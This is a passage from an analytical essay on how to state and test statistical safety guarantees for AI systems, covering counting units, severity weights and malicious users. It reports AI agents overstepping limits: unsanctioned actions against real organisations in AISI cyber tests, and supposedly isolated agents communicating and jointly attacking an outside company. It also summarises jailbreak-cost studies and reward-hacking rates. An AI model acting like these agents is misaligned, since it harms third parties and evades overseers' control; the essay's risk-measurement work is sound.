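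Data can be grouped in layers, such as turns within conversations and conversations within users. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for layered data developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its hierarchical model gives each group its own success rate but assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. The fewer results a group has, the further the model moves its estimate from the group's own data towards the estimates for similar groups.

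In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had estimated success rates of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is roughly two-thirds, midway between the two subjects. Luettgau and colleagues call this the intuitive answer, but it amounts to giving equal weight to each subject rather than to each question.

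They also find that ordinary error bars are much narrower than the model's intervals, and they take this as a sign that the error bars are overconfident. However, they compare error bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding result would run from about 44% to 50%, nearly the same as the model's 44% to 49%.

Hierarchical models may be more useful for small tests of agents, where each run is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. A stable estimate can still be wrong, though, because the model's starting assumptions strongly influence the result when data are scarce. A developer who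 wants to guarantee a very low failure rate would have to defend those assumptions.

### Certifying whole conversations

Testers can avoid converting between units by sampling whole conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) counts a conversation as a failure if any reply reveals the dangerous information that the scenario is about, and estimates the probability that a randomly drawn conversation fails.

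For each of 68 scenarios involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, the researchers generated 100 related queries. They linked two queries if their textual similarity measured between 0.4 and 0.8, close enough to be related but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a sequence of five different queries from this network. They defined four rules for drawing sequences, drew 50 sequences for each combination of scenario and rule, and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

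The results for two of the six models on cybercrime show how much the rule matters. Each range gives the median lower and upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals across scenarios:

| How the rule selects queries | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, sometimes adding text meant to override refusals | 2.8–20.5% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Along links between related queries | 12.3–37.1% | 47.2–75.3% |
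| Along links, ending close to the harmful goal | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Along links, adapting to refusals | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |

The random rule gave the highest failure rates for DeepSeek-R1 and the lowest for Claude Sonnet 4. A guarantee "per conversation" is therefore incomplete until the developer specifies how conversations arise. The medians also hide differences between scenarios, since up to half had upper limits above those in the table.

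Conversation length is part of the distribution too. Wang and colleagues varied it from one to nine queries in one randomly chosen scenario. The bounds generally rose with length for Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. They changed only slightly for gpt-oss, and Mistral was already highly unsafe in short conversations.

Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of single queries substantially underestimate the risk. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower confidence limit on the failure rate for conversations was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single queries in 157 of the 160 combinations of scenario and rule. But a conversation of five queries gives the model five chances to fail. If the model failed on 10% of single queries, it would fail in 41% of conversations with five independent queries. When the researchers compared against fixed five-query conversations instead,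 the lower limit was more than five points higher in only 22 combinations. Much of the apparent underestimate may therefore come from comparing different units, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only rough.

Their transcripts contain better evidence that context matters. In several examples, a model refused a query on its own but answered it after other questions. Scaling up the failure rate for isolated queries would miss this effect. But the examples were selected, so they don't show how often it happens.

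Fifty conversations can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but they are too few to support a strict guarantee. Even with no failures, the upper limit of the study's 95% interval for the failure rate would be 7.1%. To lower that limit to 0.1% by the same method, testers would need about 3,700 conversations without a failure. The bounds, like BEAVER's certificates, apply only to a distribution built for the test.

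### Agent episodes that affect one another

For an agent, the number of failures and the number of failed episodes can differ widely. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. That is 16 actions per 100 runs, but only 8.2% of runs contained any. A rate per action taken would be much lower than either figure, because each run has many steps.

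The 8.2% is an average over runs from seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

If the runs were independent, 10 failures in 122 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. But one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so a failure in one run could make another more likely. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours, most of them part of a single sustained effort. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval shows. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and some runs had faulty instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

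Agents can also influence each other while they run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the same attack on an outside company. Counting these as 700 independent failures would greatly overstate the evidence they provide about the next evaluation. By the design-effect formula, with a correlation of only 0.2, 1,200 agents in one group would provide about as much evidence as five independent ones.

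An average failure rate doesn't reveal this kind of dependence. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents a day and each has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the agents are independent, the company can expect about one failure a day. If they always fail together, it will usually go years without a failure and then have 1,000 at once. The expected total is the same, but a security team that can handle one incident a day may not be able to handle 1,000. For agents that share accounts, files or services, a developer should also state a bound for the whole group over a period such as a day.

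### Matching the unit to the claim

The most suitable unit depends on who will rely on the guarantee and what they need to know:

| Unit | What a rate per unit can hide | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The effects of earlier messages and repeated attempts | A service that answers isolated requests, such as translation |
| Turn | Whether failures fall in a few conversations or in many | How many replies human reviewers will have to check |
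| Conversation | Length, and the number of failures in each conversation | Whether a customer's enquiry will go wrong |
| Agent episode | The number of steps, and links between episodes | Whether an agent will finish a task without serious damage |
| User | How much each person uses the system | The share of people who meet a failure in a month |
| Hour of operation | The agent's speed, and how many copies run at once | An agent that runs continuously, such as one that monitors a mailbox |

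For agents, the episode is usually the best unit to count because a customer delegates a whole task and bears the consequences of any step. The guarantee should then state a maximum number of steps or the distribution of episode lengths. Otherwise, the developer could meet the limit on failures by testing short tasks, and the failure rate would rise when customers assigned longer ones. Robotaxi companies avoid this problem by counting miles instead of trips, but an agent's steps vary in risk far more than miles do, since one step may read a file and another may send a payment.

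The boundaries of a unit can also be unclear. A user may return to a conversation after a week, or an assistant may carry information from one conversation into the next. An agent may start several other agents, each with its own log. If one agent's mistake can cause another to fail, a tester who treats their logs as independent draws will overstate the amount of evidence.

Developers could settle many of these cases with data they already hold. They could measure the failure rate at each position in a conversation or episode. If the rate is constant and failures don't cluster, testers can sample single steps and calculate the rate for longer units with the compounding formula. If the rate rises, they need to test complete conversations or episodes. To test whether memory links a user's conversations, developers could check if a failure in one makes a failure in the next more likely than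 expected from the user's usual requests. They could also switch memory off for a random group of users and compare the results.

The most useful thing to publish for outsiders would be a table like the invented monthly record, showing the number of users, conversations, turns and failures, and how many users and conversations the failures affected. A regulator could then calculate the failure rate in whichever unit its rules required. To predict what would happen if people gave the system longer tasks, the regulator would also need the distribution of conversation lengths.

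## Weighting uses by frequency or by severity

A simple count of failures treats a poor film recommendation and a command that cuts off a city's electricity as one failure each. Supporters of frequency weighting accept this because outsiders can check a count. Critics would give severe failures more weight because thousands of harmless chats can hide a few dangerous uses, but this requires someone to judge how bad each failure is. *LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts an AI medical adviser that gives fatal advice once with the widespread use of ChatGPT for homework, which may leave many students learning less. People can reasonably disagree about which does more harm in total.

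*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the frequency approach. It multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to estimate the expected number of failures. In its tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies, and Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14%. If both count as failures, a gibberish reply gets the same weight as a failure to refuse.

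### Severity weights as a change of distribution

Let the severity weight w(x) be the average harm from a failure on a use of kind x, measured in multiples of the harm from a failure in casual chat. The expected harm per use is then

H = Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x)

Let W = Σ P(x) · w(x), the average weight of a use. Multiplying and dividing by W gives

H = W · Σ P_w(x) · f(x), where P_w(x) = w(x) · P(x) / W

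The values of P_w(x) add up to 1, so P_w is a probability distribution. Expected harm is therefore the average weight times the failure probability under P_w, in which high-stakes uses are more common than in reality. Choosing severity weights means choosing a reference distribution, and equal weights give back P itself. The arithmetic resembles the importance weighting of a skewed test suite, but severity weighting deliberately moves away from actual frequencies.

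Machine-learning researchers use the same result to train models when some mistakes are worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) credits Zadrozny and colleagues with showing in 2003 that minimising the error rate under the reweighted distribution also minimises expected cost under the original one. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) calls this the Translation Theorem and warns that the real costs may be unavailable.

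### An example with three kinds of use

Suppose an assistant has three kinds of use. The last two columns show the weighted distribution for two different weights on infrastructure agents, which control systems such as power grids:

| Kind of use | Share of uses | Weight | Weighted share, infrastructure at 100,000 | Weighted share, infrastructure at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 98.99% | 1 | 8.3% | 33.1% |
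| Medical questions | 1% | 100 | 8.3% | 33.4% |
| Infrastructure agents | 0.01% | 100,000 or 10,000 | 83.4% | 33.4% |

With the higher weight, a kind of use that accounts for one in 10,000 uses makes up five-sixths of the weighted distribution. Dividing that weight by ten makes the three kinds of use count about equally.

Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of casual chats, 0.5% of medical questions and 2% of infrastructure tasks. The ordinary failure probability is 0.104%, and it would rise only to 0.114% if the infrastructure agents failed every time. The severity-weighted failure probability is 1.72% with the higher weight and 0.87% with the lower one. Expected harm falls by more, from 0.206 to 0.026 units per use, because the average weight also falls.

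The choice of weight can also reverse a decision. Suppose an update reduces medical failures from 0.5% to 0.2% but raises infrastructure failures from 2% to 2.1%. The update reduces expected harm if the infrastructure weight is below 30,000 and increases it if the weight is higher.

Weighting also changes which uses testers examine. If they draw 3,000 uses at random from P, there is a 74% chance that none involves an infrastructure agent. To sample from P_w with the higher weight, they could keep every infrastructure task in the logs, one medical question in 1,000 and one casual chat in 100,000. About 25 million logged uses would then yield 3,000 test cases, about 2,500 of them infrastructure tasks.

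Severity weights don't prevent all dilution, however. If casual chat doubled and nothing else changed, expected harm per use would fall by about half, even though the agents would cause just as many blackouts. A developer that reports expected harm per use should therefore also report total expected harm per month.

### From failure to harm

Part of the disagreement about weights concerns facts rather than values, because many failures do no damage. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, an untested framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits expected loss into three factors:

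expected loss = P(failure) · P(harm given failure) · average severity of the harm

The weight w(x) is the product of the last two factors. If engineers check an infrastructure agent's commands and stop nine in ten harmful commands, the agent's weight falls from 100,000 to 10,000. The developer could test this by inserting harmful commands and counting how many the engineers stop. The formula leaves out harm without a technical failure, such as when a system does damage while working as intended or because someone misuses it. Srivastava treats such harm separately.

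### One figure, severity tiers or risk classes

A single expected-harm figure makes it easy to compare two versions of a system, but a drop in minor failures can offset a rise in severe ones. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a monthly failure budget in which a critical failure counts three times and a high-severity one twice. In its example, a credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, while a customer chatbot has two high-severity failures in 500,000. The credit assistant triggers a warning, which *Evaluation Blindness* attributes to the severity weights. But its failure rate is five times the chatbot's even with equal weights, and the chosen weights raise the ratio only to 6.25. The weights also count two critical failures the same as three high-severity ones, which would be hard to defend if "critical" included deaths.

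Srivastava rejects a composite score and instead lets assessors estimate the probability of reaching each level of severity. The framework does not convert non-monetary harms into prices to add them to financial losses. Assessors can also prohibit an outcome, whatever the commercial benefit.

With severity tiers, a developer sets a separate limit for each level, such as one minor failure in 100 uses and one catastrophic failure in a million, without having to decide how many minor failures equal one catastrophe. Tiers also let Waymo report injuries separately from less serious crashes. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four tiers from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing, a critical one requires human review, a marginal one leads to periodic sampling, and software handles a negligible one.

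Tiers can also make testing easier. If only infrastructure agents can cause a catastrophe, and they remain at most 0.01% of uses, the limit of one in a million is met if they fail catastrophically at most 1% of the time. Completing 299 representative tasks without a catastrophe would be enough to show this at 95% confidence. This depends on correctly identifying every use that could cause a catastrophe.

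Car makers use a third approach, set out in the road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, the driver's exposure to the situation, and its controllability, meaning how easily an average driver could avoid the harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes severity ratings from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure ratings from E0 to E4, and controllability ratings up to C3, the hardest to control. Engineers can add the three numbers to find the event's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, which has the strictest requirements, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A respectively. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D and the failure of both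 rear lights as an example of ASIL A.

Adding levels is roughly like multiplying probabilities and harms if each level is a similar multiple of the one below. But the severity scale stops at S3, so an accident that kills one person can receive the same rating as one that kills a thousand. An infrastructure agent rated S3, E1 and C3 would total 7 and receive only ASIL A, even though such agents dominate the weighted distribution in the example above. For an electricity company that uses the agent all day, exposure might be E4, which would raise the total to 10 and the class to D, so the company must still decide whose usage determines exposure.

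Controllability is useful for AI agents because it shows what is lost when people stop checking each action. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supplementing the usual controllability assessment with evidence of how well the vehicle can fall back to a safe state on its own and how predictable its behaviour is to others. Strong evidence on these points does not offset severity or exposure. For an AI agent, equivalent evidence might include how well it can undo an action and how clearly it signals what it will do next.

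### Frequency–consequence curves

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and industrial sites often plot the expected frequency of accidents at or above each level of severity. In this frequency–consequence curve, F(N) might be the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit line that the curve must stay below. The line sets a limit at every level of severity, like a continuous set of tiers, so a low rate of small accidents can't compensate for too many large ones.

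The slope of the limit line reflects a judgement about how much rarer larger accidents must be. Accidents with at least ten times as many deaths are allowed a tenth as often if F(N) = c/N, and only a hundredth as often if F(N) = c/N².

The slope also determines how much catastrophes contribute to expected harm. Adding F(N) over every whole number N from 1 upwards gives the expected number of deaths per year. If the curve follows c/N up to 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population, the total is about 23.4c, and accidents that kill no more than 1,000 people account for less than a third of it. Under c/N², the total is about 1.64c, nearly all of it from small accidents. Researchers therefore can't estimate expected harm from data on small accidents unless they also know how quickly the curve falls at larger sizes.

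Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, applies a similar curve from earthquake research to factual errors. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 openly available language models and used other models to score each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. Near the severe end of the scale, the fitted relation is

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m

where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. According to these slopes, each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Models with the same error rate can therefore differ in how often they make severe errors.

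The curves were much worse at prediction. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for most of the 21 models and came within a factor of 1.5 for only four. The scale also measures how wrong an answer is rather than how much harm it causes, so an invented court ruling could receive the same score in a pub quiz as in a legal filing.

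### How developers report severity

AI companies mostly assess catastrophic risks with thresholds, and common misbehaviour by measuring how often it occurs. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, systemic risk includes the possibility that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model in the top tier for biological and chemical risk, for example, can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of several such harms, but it also relies on "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

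OpenAI determined that two models it released in 2026 both met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). These ratings describe what the models could help someone do, but don't give the probability that a use will end in disaster.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes probability and severity in words. It calls expected harm from known misalignment "low" and says that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. Anthropic also makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, a useful distinction that a single failure rate would not show. But an outsider can't tell from "low" whether Anthropic means one expected death a year or one in a thousand years.

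Measured rates have the opposite weakness, because they don't account for severity. Williams and colleagues forecast a separate rate for each kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator more than twice as often as it produced content about violent wrongdoing, so adding the rates would make calculator hacking appear the larger problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps hazards separate. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it reports rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking, or cheating on a task. The misuse figures are the chance that one attack attempt succeeds, while the cheating figure is a share of agent runs, so even severity weights would not justify adding them.

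### Unbounded and unforeseen harms

Weights for catastrophic harm may have no agreed upper limit. If the infrastructure weight in the example were 10 million, those agents would make up 99.8% of the weighted distribution, and the guarantee would provide almost no information about the other uses. If the average weight W were infinite, P_w would not exist. A developer could cap the weights, but the cap might determine the result. It is usually better to set a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe and use weights only for harms that people can reasonably compare.

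Severity is also hard to judge before the damage occurs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. If one faulty update in 10,000 costs $2 billion and the others cost $1,000 each, the average cost is about $201,000. But a sample of 1,000 faulty updates has a 90% chance of including no $2 billion failure, in which case the sample average is only $1,000.

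Developers can partly avoid this problem by judging the stakes before a failure happens. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by how far the harm could spread, whether people can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent has, and whether anyone could detect the failure in time. For a software update, a developer can check how many machines are connected and whether the developer can withdraw the update. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

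Defenders of severity weighting can reply that frequency weighting is subjective too, because it treats all harms as equal. In the example, equal weights make 100 wrong medical answers as bad as 100 poor replies in casual chat, which few people would accept. But frequency weighting has a practical advantage, because a developer can't improve a plain count by arguing that the worst failures were less serious than they looked. This is a reason to publish counts for each tier alongside any weighted figure, so that readers can apply their own weights.

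### Agreement between raters and data on incidents

A severity scale is useful in a guarantee only if different people apply it similarly. Wang had three experts independently score 519 answers. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers, was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. For language-model judges, it was 0.374 for one judge and 0.545 for the average of two. By the usual formula for averaging raters, about ten such judges would be needed to match the reliability of the three experts' average.

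Adding judges would not correct a bias they all share, and Zhao points out that agreement between them can't reveal it. Wang found that 33.5% of the ratings were too severe in an audited set of answers that language models had rated as moderate errors. Simple rules can also do better than language models at this kind of task. *SAFARI* (2026) tested 18 language-model configurations on ISO 26262 classifications, and a rule-based program beat 12 of them on severity and 13 on controllability, but lost to all 18 on exposure.

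People may also agree more easily about factual errors than about harm. Google DeepMind has written that society should decide whether a harm counts as severe. Its outside reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths from one incident. An accident with 70 deaths and little other damage would count as severe under OpenAI's definition but not under the reviewers'. Zhao adds that the people who rate a system's answers may have different preferences from its users. Developers could give the same cases to doctors, engineers and ordinary users and publish how much the groups' weights differ. If every group put the infrastructure weight above 30,000, they could agree to reject the update in the example without agreeing on the exact weight.

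Incident data would help with the factual part of the weights. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Such reports can show how a failure leads to damage and which safeguards stop it. To estimate severity weights, researchers would also need records of similar failures that did no damage, because the worst cases alone would make failures look more dangerous than they are.

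## Mixing ordinary and malicious users

Most people who get a harmful answer never asked for one, but some users cause severe failures on purpose. An attacker may keep changing a request until the system produces a harmful answer. A guarantee for a whole service has to account for both kinds of user.

Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad, has a simple model for this. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber analysed measurements that mostly follow a bell curve but include a small share of gross errors, which can take any value. One such error can ruin an average. If 999 readings are 10 and one is a million, the average is about 1,010.

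Applied to an AI system, Huber's contamination model treats each use as a draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of ordinary use alone, ε is the share of uses that are hostile, and Q is the distribution of hostile uses, which can be anything.

### The bound

Let a be the failure probability for ordinary uses. Nobody knows Q, so the developer assumes that hostile uses fail at the highest rate any attacker can reach, b. The overall failure probability is then at most

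(1 − ε) · a + ε · b

Suppose that ordinary uses fail once in 100,000, one use in 1,000 is hostile, and every attack succeeds. The bound is 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 1, or about 1 in 990. Eliminating every ordinary failure would improve it only to 1 in 1,000. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, the two groups contribute about equally and the bound is about 1 in 50,000.

| Hostile share of uses | Bound if 1% of attacks succeed | Bound if all attacks succeed |
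|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

The bound for an assistant with a new email tool had the same form. But a sample of email tasks can support a limit on the failure rate for those tasks, because people who use email don't search for the assistant's weaknesses. Attackers do, so a sample of past attacks is much weaker evidence about future ones.

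### Repeated attempts

Limiting attacks to a 1% success rate gives little protection against someone who can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300.

How much attackers affect the guarantee depends on whether the sampling unit is a conversation or a user. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker who starts 100 conversations a month, while ordinary users start ten each. Attackers then account for about 1% of conversations. If ordinary conversations fail once in 100,000 and attacks succeed 1% of the time, about one conversation in 9,200 fails. But about one user in 1,400 has at least one failure in a month, and most of those users are attackers.

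Real attempts are rarely independent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI test in which a model first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, then gave full instructions after thousands of automated prompts. If each attempt had a fixed 1% chance of success, the probability of 1,000 refusals in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. Either the chance per attempt was far below 1%, or the later prompts were better than the earlier ones. Older models complied after far fewer attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports an early AISI test in which four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times.

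An attacker who finds a reliable method can reuse it or pass it on. The success rate of attacks may then jump from nearly zero to nearly one, although the model hasn't changed.

### Hostile use in public chats

Huber treated ε as a known number, but an AI developer has to estimate it. Public collections of chats are the most accessible evidence. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents a million conversations from a free online service, *WildChat* (2024) analyses the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's researchers later used in place of private logs, and *ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbot platforms. The flagged shares come from OpenAI's moderation tool, another classifier called Detoxify, or both:

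| Collection | What the share measures | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with any flagged message | 5% |
| WildChat | User turns flagged by either detector | 10.46% |
| WildChat | User turns flagged by both detectors | 3.73% |
| ShareChat | Conversations with toxic user content | 6.8–9.7%, depending on the detector |

The platform matters too. In ShareChat, the share was roughly 3% to 4% for Perplexity and 11% to 13% for Grok.

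None of these figures estimates ε, because offensive text is not the same as hostile use. Of the WildChat user turns that the moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual. It flagged only about 0.7% of all user turns solely for other reasons. A hostile prompt can also look innocent. *ToxicChat* (2023), which labels chats by hand, has a separate label for seemingly harmless text meant to trick a chatbot into producing toxic content, and suggests that detectors might struggle with such prompts.

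The flagged share also depends on which conversations count. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) started with 777,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed those that probably came from automated scripts, which left 295,000. If 5% of the original conversations were flagged, the flagged share of the remainder could range from zero, if scripts wrote all the flagged conversations, to about 13%, if people wrote them all.

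Detector errors can easily exceed the quantity researchers want to measure. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are hostile, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 2.08% of all conversations. Researchers who know both error rates can calculate the true 0.1% from this figure. But if they believe the false-alarm rate is 1.5% instead of 2%, they will estimate a hostile share of 0.74%, more than seven times the true figure.

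### Bans and threat reports

Developers know more about their users than outside researchers do, but their published figures don't show what share of users is hostile either. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans in each half-year. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. Its *System Trust and Reporting* gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (2025 edition), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

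The almost eightfold rise could reflect more users, more misuse or better detection. What Anthropic counts may also have changed. The 2025 editions mention violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also ban users for being under 18. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts with these figures, so outsiders can't calculate the share that were banned. Some bans are also mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, or about 11%.

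According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. We can't calculate ε from this ratio, even for fraud alone, without knowing what share of traffic involves scams.

Enforcement also changes the logs from which a developer would estimate ε. A ban removes an attacker's later requests, unless the attacker comes back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned. A refusal can raise the number of malicious requests in the logs if the attacker rephrases the request 50 times, or lower it if the attacker switches to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their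 work, so a single developer may see only part of an operation.

Malicious use can look harmless. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running fake political personas also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Malicious use can also come from an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting by account would have attributed this traffic to the company.

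These problems mostly make estimates of ε too low, but counting blocked requests biases them upward. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block some requests that are probably harmless.

A developer can measure the overall failure rate of past traffic without knowing ε, because a random sample of logs already includes successful attacks. Williams and colleagues measured 15.9 flagged replies about violent wrongdoing per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. If hostile users caused all of them, that rate could reflect about 16 hostile requests per 100,000 that all succeeded, or 1,590 with a 1% success rate. If attackers then found a method that always worked, the failure rate would rise a hundredfold in the second case but stay the same in the first.

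### When the share is the wrong quantity

Even an accurate ε can be a poor measure of danger when one success is enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic's threat report, which covers notable cases rather than typical misuse, describes a criminal group that broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. More ordinary traffic would lower ε and improve the bound without making this group any less dangerous.

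Governments may also react to a single attack method, even if it is rarely used. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so the report may have shown little added danger, but measuring the attack's share of traffic would not have helped determine this.

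The model also treats ε and b as independent, although people attack more often when attacks are more likely to succeed. Suppose that 0.1% of uses are hostile, 1% of attacks succeed, and the bound is 1 in 50,000. If a method that works 75% of the time then becomes public, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,300 with the same hostile share. If there are also ten times as many attacks, it rises to about 1 in 130.

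The safeguards of other models also affect ε. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A well-protected model may therefore have few attackers partly because its competitors are easier to misuse, and it could gain attackers when those competitors' safeguards improve.

### Separate claims for users and attackers

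A developer can avoid mixing ordinary and malicious users by making a separate claim about each. The first claim bounds the failure rate for ordinary users, based on a random sample of their conversations. The second states how much money, time and skill an attacker needs to make the system fail in a specified way. Zhao also calls for a separate security argument.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the second quantity in dollars. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates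 that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much effort its own experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, the speaker says that the latest models take from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the provider, and that some kinds of request are much easier to get through than others. A claim about effort therefore has to specify the kind of harm.

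These figures are easier to interpret than ε, but they are not guarantees. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The $14,000 is the cost of finding a method, and using a published one may cost almost nothing. Even $14,000 might not deter the criminals in Anthropic's report, some of whom stole millions of payment card records from one company and demanded a ransom.

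Red-team results can support a statistical claim if the developer treats each team as one draw. Suppose ten independent teams each spend 100 hours on a model and all fail. By the clean-run formula, the chance that another such team would succeed is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 teams, all failing. Anthropic reports that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. This is reassuring, but the total doesn't show how many independent attempts were made.

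A developer could then replace ε with a count of attackers. If N_k attackers a year have budget k, and each succeeds with probability q_k, the expected number of successful attackers is

Σ N_k · q_k

For example, 1,000 casual attackers with a 0.1% chance each would produce one success a year, while ten well-funded teams with a 26% chance each would produce 2.6. The teams make up 1% of attackers but account for most of the successes. This estimate doesn't change when more ordinary users join, but it still requires guessing the number of attackers.

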